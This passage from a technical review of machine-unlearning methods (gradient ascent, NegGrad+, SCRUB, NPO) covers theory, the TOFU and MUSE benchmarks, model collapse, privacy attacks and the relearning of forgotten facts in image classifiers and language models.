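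Their first theoretical result concerns forget sets chosen at random. The retrained model has never seen these images, so for that model they are just another test set. If the forget set contains m images, the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its test accuracy by at least ε is at most

2 × exp(−2mε²)

For 1,000 images and a difference of five percentage points, the bound is about 1.3 percent. The paper concludes that unlearning a random set by ascent must damage the model, which is too strong a conclusion. The original model usually does better on the forget set than on test images, so its forget accuracy should fall, but only to its test accuracy. The bound is a good argument against ascent without a stopping rule, and it supports the kind of target that SCRUB+R uses. It describes the retrained model, so it applies to any unlearning method.

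#### A case where early stopping cannot help

The second result covers NegGrad+ in a simplified form of logistic regression. In the simplest version, each example has one active feature, equal to +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The loss is exp(−y w·x), where y is the label, plus a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of w. The weight w of each feature then satisfies

w × exp(w) = s/λ

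where s depends on how common the feature is. For the original model, s is the feature's share of all the training data, and for the retrained model it is the share of the retain set. For NegGrad+ with equal weight on both sets, s is the share of the retain set minus the share of the forget set.

Suppose there are 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples, and the feature is active in 90 of the retained and 5 of the forgotten ones. With λ = 0.01, the solutions are:

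| Model | s | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5% | 1.71 |
| Retrained | 10% | 1.75 |
| NegGrad+ | 10% − 5% = 5% | 1.33 |

Deleting the forget set makes this feature slightly more common, so its correct weight is higher than its original value, but NegGrad+ lowers it. Every step towards the NegGrad+ solution therefore makes this weight worse, and no checkpoint along the way improves on the original value.

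If the feature had been active in 20 of the forgotten examples, s would be 11 percent for the original model and 10 percent for the retrained one, but −10 percent for NegGrad+. NegGrad+ would move the weight toward the correct value, pass it and keep going forever, because its objective has no minimum. Stopping at the right moment would work for this feature.

How much this matters in practice depends on the weight given to forgetting. The theorem weights the two sets equally, whereas Kurmanji and colleagues used a β of 0.9999 when forgetting 100 of 40,000 images. With their numbers, the same algebra puts the two solutions on opposite sides only if the feature's frequency in the forget set is between about 90% and 100% of its frequency in the retain set. In the example above, the lower limit is one-eleventh. The theorem is therefore less relevant to a carefully tuned NegGrad+ than the paper's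 title suggests. The paper extends the result to features that partly overlap, but relies on numerical calculations to show how often it holds for them.

#### The four-point example

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a small example in which further training on the retain set cannot repair the damage. A model with two weights, a and b, classifies a number x using the score ax + bx². The training data contain several copies of each of four points, and the developer wants the model to forget two of the four copies at x = 4.

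| x | Label | Copies in the original data | Copies after deletion | Effective copies under NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | negative | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | positive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | negative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | positive | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The model cannot get all four points right. To make x = 3 negative while keeping the first two points correct, the curve must bend downwards, which also makes x = 4 negative. The original model misclassifies the single copy at x = 3 and gets 13 of 14 right. The retrained model makes the same error and gets 11 of 12 right.

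Under NegGrad+, ascent on the two forgotten copies of x = 4 exactly cancels descent on the two retained ones, so x = 4 has no effect on training. The best solution now gets x = 3 right and x = 4 wrong. This fits all 10 copies that still affect training, but only 10 of the 12 that the developer wanted to keep. The solution is also close to a local minimum of the ordinary loss, where small changes to the weights only increase the loss, so further training on the retain set can leave the model stuck.

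The exact cancellation is contrived, though the authors note that a similar example exists for any ratio between the two step sizes. They acknowledge that their models are simple and that more complex models or methods might avoid the problem. Their experiments and their theorems about ascent cover NegGrad and NegGrad+ but not SCRUB; they say only that SCRUB faces similar challenges. SCRUB's max-steps closely resemble ascent, so overshooting is a reasonable worry, but nobody has proved that SCRUB moves in the wrong direction in these examples.

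### How far NegGrad+ ends up from retraining

Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, calculate the distance between the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models. For linear regression with NegGrad+, the difference on any set of inputs a is exactly

(ρ/n) K_af (I − (ρ/n) K_ff)⁻¹ e_f

Here n is the number of training examples, ρ is the weight of a forgotten example relative to a retained one, I is the identity matrix, and e_f contains the retrained model's errors on the forget set. The matrix K_af measures how strongly a change aimed at the forgotten examples affects the outputs on a.

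The two most important versions of this matrix are the *forget self-leverage*, K_ff, and the *retain cross-leverage*, K_rf. K_ff is large when the forgotten examples are unusual compared with the retain set, and it controls how much the errors grow. K_rf measures how much the change also affects the retained examples.

When only one example is forgotten, NegGrad+ multiplies the retrained model's error on that example by 1/(1 − s), where s is ρ/n times the example's self-leverage. The error doubles at s = 0.5 and grows tenfold at s = 0.9, and at s = 1 the objective no longer has a unique minimum. So even if training runs to the end, NegGrad+ overshoots the retrained model's error unless ρ is zero or the retrained model already predicts the example perfectly.

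For neural networks, the formula is only an approximation near the retrained model. In tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, its predictions for NegGrad+ and two related methods correlated well with the actual differences (0.89 to 0.98 on the forget set, 0.72 to 0.97 on retained examples). But the relative errors ranged from 25 to 84 percent, so the formula predicts the pattern of the damage better than its size. It did not work for NegGrad, which has no retain term to keep it near the retrained model, and the analysis does not include SCRUB.

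The same paper shows more directly that forget error can be unreliable as a stopping rule. When four methods forgot a whole class of digits, they all had a forget error of 100 percent and almost the same forget loss, but the typical distance between their outputs and the retrained model's on those digits varied by a factor of about 58.

### Information left inside the classifier

A model can also stop predicting a class while keeping the features that distinguish it. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, test for this by trying to restore the class without training on real images. They feed random feature vectors into the classifier's last layer and label the low-confidence ones as the forgotten class. They then retrain only that layer, using high-confidence vectors to preserve the other classes, and check whether the model recognises real images of the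 forgotten class again.

Recovery alone doesn't prove that unlearning failed, because features learned from other classes can be enough to pick out a new one. The retrained model is therefore an essential control. The average accuracy on the forgotten class after this test, using a ResNet-18, was:

| Dataset | SCRUB | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 46.7% |
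| TinyImageNet | 35.8% | 39.4% |

Before the test, accuracy on the forgotten class was at most 1 percent on average for every model in the table. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, SCRUB resisted recovery of the class about as well as retraining did, but on CIFAR-100 the class was much easier to recover. On TinyImageNet, however, an older attack that uses five real images of the forgotten class restored average accuracy to 59.2 percent after SCRUB and only 4.2 percent after retraining. SCRUB+R would not have detected this, because the forget error already matched the retrained model's.

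## Gradient ascent and SCRUB as baselines for language models

Jang and colleagues brought gradient ascent to language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), which later papers usually cite for the method. The method needs very little change because a language model is also a classifier. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the token that actually follows serves as the training label. The loss on a passage is the sum of the cross-entropy losses on its tokens. If the three tokens of an answer get probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, which add up to 2.41. This equals −log 0.09, where 0.09 is the probability of the whole answer.

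Gradient ascent (GA) raises this loss on the passages in the forget set. NegGrad+, usually called gradient difference in this field, also lowers the loss on other text. In SCRUB, the teacher and the student process the same passage, and d compares their probabilities for all possible next tokens at every position.

SCRUB's max-step is close to gradient ascent only when the teacher is confident, and a language model is often unsure of the next token. If the teacher gives the true token a probability of 0.3, the student can move away from the teacher either by lowering that probability, as gradient ascent does, or by raising it, for example to 0.9. For memorised passages, which are the usual target, the two methods should update the model in much the same direction.

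### The TOFU benchmark

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gave the field a common test built on 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. The model's earlier training included nothing about these authors, so researchers can produce the retrained model with only a second fine-tuning run that leaves out the forget set.

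TOFU has two main scores. *Model utility* measures how well the model still answers questions about the other fictitious authors, real authors and general facts. *Forget quality* measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one. For each forgotten question, the benchmark computes the ratio between each model's probabilities for the correct answer and for wrong ones. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether these ratios have the same distribution in both models. Researchers commonly treat a value above 0.05 as success.

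A p-value is an awkward score because it depends on the number of questions. Forgetting 1 percent of the authors involves 40 questions, and a method can then pass the test with a gap of up to about 0.30 between the two cumulative distributions. With 300 questions, the gap can be no more than about 0.11. Any method therefore passes more easily when the forget set is small.

Maini and colleagues found that none of the baselines they tried, including GA and gradient difference, unlearned effectively. Both methods have since been standard comparisons, as TOFU became what *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the "de facto testbed" for language-model unlearning.

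### Collapse into broken text

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tracked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model during GA. Its utility soon fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly, then fell as the model began to repeat words or produce gibberish. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the authors, GA and gradient difference both reached their best forget quality at the sixth update and then got drastically worse. Gibberish scores badly even on forgetting because the retrained model answers the same questions in fluent sentences with the wrong details.

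*Stable Forgetting* traces the problem to weights and gradients growing uncontrollably under ascent. This growth can start in the last layer and spread to earlier ones. The paper's theorem covers pure ascent, but the researchers saw the same growth with gradient difference, where gradients in the feedforward layers reached a size of about 100,000.

Their remedy builds on *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, ABᵀ. The bounded version adds φ(ABᵀ) instead, where φ applies a sine or hyperbolic tangent to each entry. No weight can then move by more than 1, however large the loss gradient is, and with the sine the gradients stayed between about 10 and 100. Applying φ to the full weights would not work, because it would overwrite what the model had learned.

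### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their method, negative preference optimization (NPO), comes from a way of training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats each forget-set answer as a rejected one and does without the preferred one. Let r be the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. NPO minimises

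(2/β) × (mean of log(1 + r^β) on the forget set)

where β is a positive number unrelated to the β of NegGrad+. Unlike GA's objective, this loss cannot fall below zero. The gradient for each answer is the GA gradient multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like GA. The weight then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely:

| r | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.01 |
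|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻² | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000002 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | practically 0 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

The lower rows are realistic because r is measured over the whole answer, so halving the probability of each of 20 tokens reduces r to about 10⁻⁶.

The last column shows NPO reducing to GA. For small β, log(1 + r^β) is approximately log 2 + (β/2) log r. Multiplying by 2/β gives a constant plus log r, and minimising log r is equivalent to gradient ascent on the answer's loss.

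NPO slows the drift away from the original model but does not stop it. For logistic regression on nearly orthogonal inputs, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance grows linearly with the number of steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but their language-model experiments used AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so probably cancels part of the slowdown.

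On TOFU, only NPO and its variants reached a forget quality above 0.05 when forgetting 5 percent of the authors. At 10 percent, only NPO with an added retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility. The researchers were surprised that the retain loss improved forgetting as well as utility. They suspect that it preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model behaves like the retrained one.

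*Simplicity Prevails*, which introduced the NPO variant SimNPO, criticises NPO for using the original model as the reference. Every answer starts with a weight of 1, however strongly the model has memorised it, so the weighting has little effect early on and divides the unlearning effort poorly between easy and hard examples. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that GA removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO, so NPO gains some of its stability by forgetting less.

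### Scores on later benchmarks

*Stable Forgetting* compares these methods at forgetting 10 percent of the authors in TOFU, using Phi-1.5, a smaller model. Most of the baseline scores come from earlier papers. The overlap columns show, from 0 to 1, how closely the wording of the model's answers matches that of the training answers.

| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set |
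|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| GA | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient difference | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference, LoRA | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Entropy method, LoRA | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Gradient difference, sine adapters | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.91 |

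NPO beats both baselines here, but its score is still far below 0.05. With ordinary adapters, gradient difference damaged the answers it was meant to retain more than those it was meant to forget. Sine adapters fixed this, which is good evidence that uncontrolled weight growth caused much of the problem.

The paper's claimed improvement of about three orders of magnitude over the strongest baseline leaves out the entropy method in its own table, which makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible and scores nearly as well as the paper's method. Both methods also go further than retraining does. Their answers to forgotten questions share much less wording with the training answers than the retrained model's do (0.22 and 0.14 against 0.43), so someone reading the answers could probably tell either model from the retrained one despite the excellent p-values.

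A method can also preserve utility but forget poorly. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) attributes gradient difference's drop in utility to the ascent term and shows that replacing that term with an "inverted hinge loss" largely prevents the drop. In the comparison above, the inverted hinge loss kept utility at 0.51, but its forget quality of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ was hardly better than the original model's.

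NPO can also collapse. On MUSE, a benchmark that uses real news articles, *Stable Forgetting* lists a score of zero for both GA and NPO on questions about the news the model was supposed to keep, compared with 55.2 for the original model.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) put the main benchmarks and methods into one code library, partly because researchers had been using different versions of the same method. NPO, for example, was formulated differently for TOFU and MUSE. The team ranked eight methods on ten metrics, and SimNPO came first, though they warn that the ranking procedure has limitations.

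The metrics were tested on 30 models that had learned the forget-set facts in various forms and 30 that had not. An ideal metric would always give a higher score to a model that knows the facts than to one that does not. Wording overlap did so in only 79 percent of the possible pairs of one model from each group.

### An early privacy test on PaLM 2

TOFU's forget quality compares whole distributions of answers, so it can miss what an attack tailored to each example would find. In 2024, Hayes and colleagues ran such an attack, U-LiRA, on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses, plus three planted sets of 100 examples each: random strings, invented private information such as a named person's salary, and false or adversarial answers to harmless questions. After 15 epochs the model could complete every planted example from its prompt.

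The researchers then tried to remove one set at a time, with NegGrad or by continuing to train on retained data only. Neither method withstood the U-LiRA attack. With training on retained data, the attack's accuracy never fell below 80 percent for the private information or the false answers. For the random strings, it dropped sharply after two epochs but returned to its original level by the tenth, because the model's loss on them had become conspicuously large.

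It is puzzling that training on other text would have this effect on random strings. The paper describes a follow-up experiment as NegGrad in the main text but as training on retained data in a figure caption, so some labels may be mixed up. Both methods fail whichever label is right.

Hayes and colleagues left SCRUB out. They thought it could be adapted to text, but that it might be unfair to test it on a task it was not designed for.

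### SCRUB and relearning

*To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024), by George-Octavian Barbulescu and SCRUB co-author Peter Triantafillou, argued that unlearning in language models should treat each passage according to how strongly the model has memorised it. This is consistent with the trouble Hayes and colleagues had in finding one stopping point for every example.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, ran SCRUB itself on a language model, alongside GA and NPO. They made a Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors, then trained it further on harmless data to see whether it would again give those authors' full names when asked. One harmless dataset contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions worded almost like the test questions ("What is the full name of the author born in…?"), but about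 authors the model was allowed to remember.

SCRUB suppressed the names in fewer steps than GA or NPO, but it was also the easiest to undo. Training on the similarly worded questions brought the forgotten names back completely, although these questions never mention the forgotten authors. Training on the questions about those authors, which often include their names, was much less effective for all three methods. In one set of results, for which the paper does not specify the unlearning method, the model gave 20 percent of the names after 11 steps of training on the similarly worded questions and 80 percent after 23. Training on the questions about the authors brought back none, even after 47 steps.

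As a control, the researchers gave a retrained model the same further training, and it produced none of the names. The unlearned models must therefore have retained them.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating an answer's standard phrasing from the name it contains. Unlearning raised the loss on the phrasing more than on the name. When they supplied the opening words ("The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City… is"), the unlearned model completed about 90 percent of the answers with the correct name. Further training on similar questions restores the phrasing, and the model then produces the name.

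This happens because gradient ascent sums the loss over tokens, so each word of the phrasing counts as much as a word of the name. The phrasing also recurs in many answers, so its gradients add up. SCRUB's max-step has the same weakness because it rewards the student for departing from the teacher at every position.

Rewording the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning helped a great deal. After 50 steps of GA on the reworded questions, further training no longer brought back any names. The model also kept more of what it was meant to retain. Its overlap on retained answers was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after ordinary GA, which had badly damaged the model. The researchers demonstrated this remedy with GA, so it may not help SCRUB as much.

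### How fair are the comparisons?

A baseline is only informative if researchers tune it as carefully as their own method. In their main experiments, Yoon and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three methods, so SCRUB's suppression could have been faster only because that rate was more aggressive for SCRUB. However, similarly worded questions remained the more dangerous kind when the researchers updated all the weights and used different rates.

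Zhang and colleagues also used one learning rate for every method on TOFU. They reported each method's best checkpoint, but for the larger forget sets they measured forget quality only once per epoch, or about every 6 updates when forgetting 5 percent of the authors and every 13 when forgetting 10 percent. When forgetting 1 percent, GA's forget quality peaked at the sixth update and soon fell, so they could have missed a similar peak in the harder tasks. Picking the best checkpoint also requires a retrained model for comparison, which would not normally be available, so the published scores overstate how well every method would do in practice.

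The weight on the retain loss matters at least as much. Zhang and colleagues varied it from 0 to 5 for NPO, and used a weight of 5 to forget 50 percent of the authors and 12 to forget 90 percent. The weight should be tuned in the same way for gradient difference, because NegGrad+ depended strongly on it in the image experiments.

Beating even a well-tuned baseline can be weak evidence of unlearning. Any method that leaves the model able to write sentences will beat GA on utility, even if the model has forgotten nothing. A higher forget loss is no better evidence, because Zhao and colleagues found that models with the same forget loss can behave very differently.

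Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found no family of methods that matches retraining. In their view, ascent starts a new training path rather than retracing the original one, and so leaves most of the model's internal representations of the data in place. The relearning experiment supports this view for GA, NPO and SCRUB. It is a more demanding test than comparing the three methods with each other, because the retrained model passed it and produced no names.
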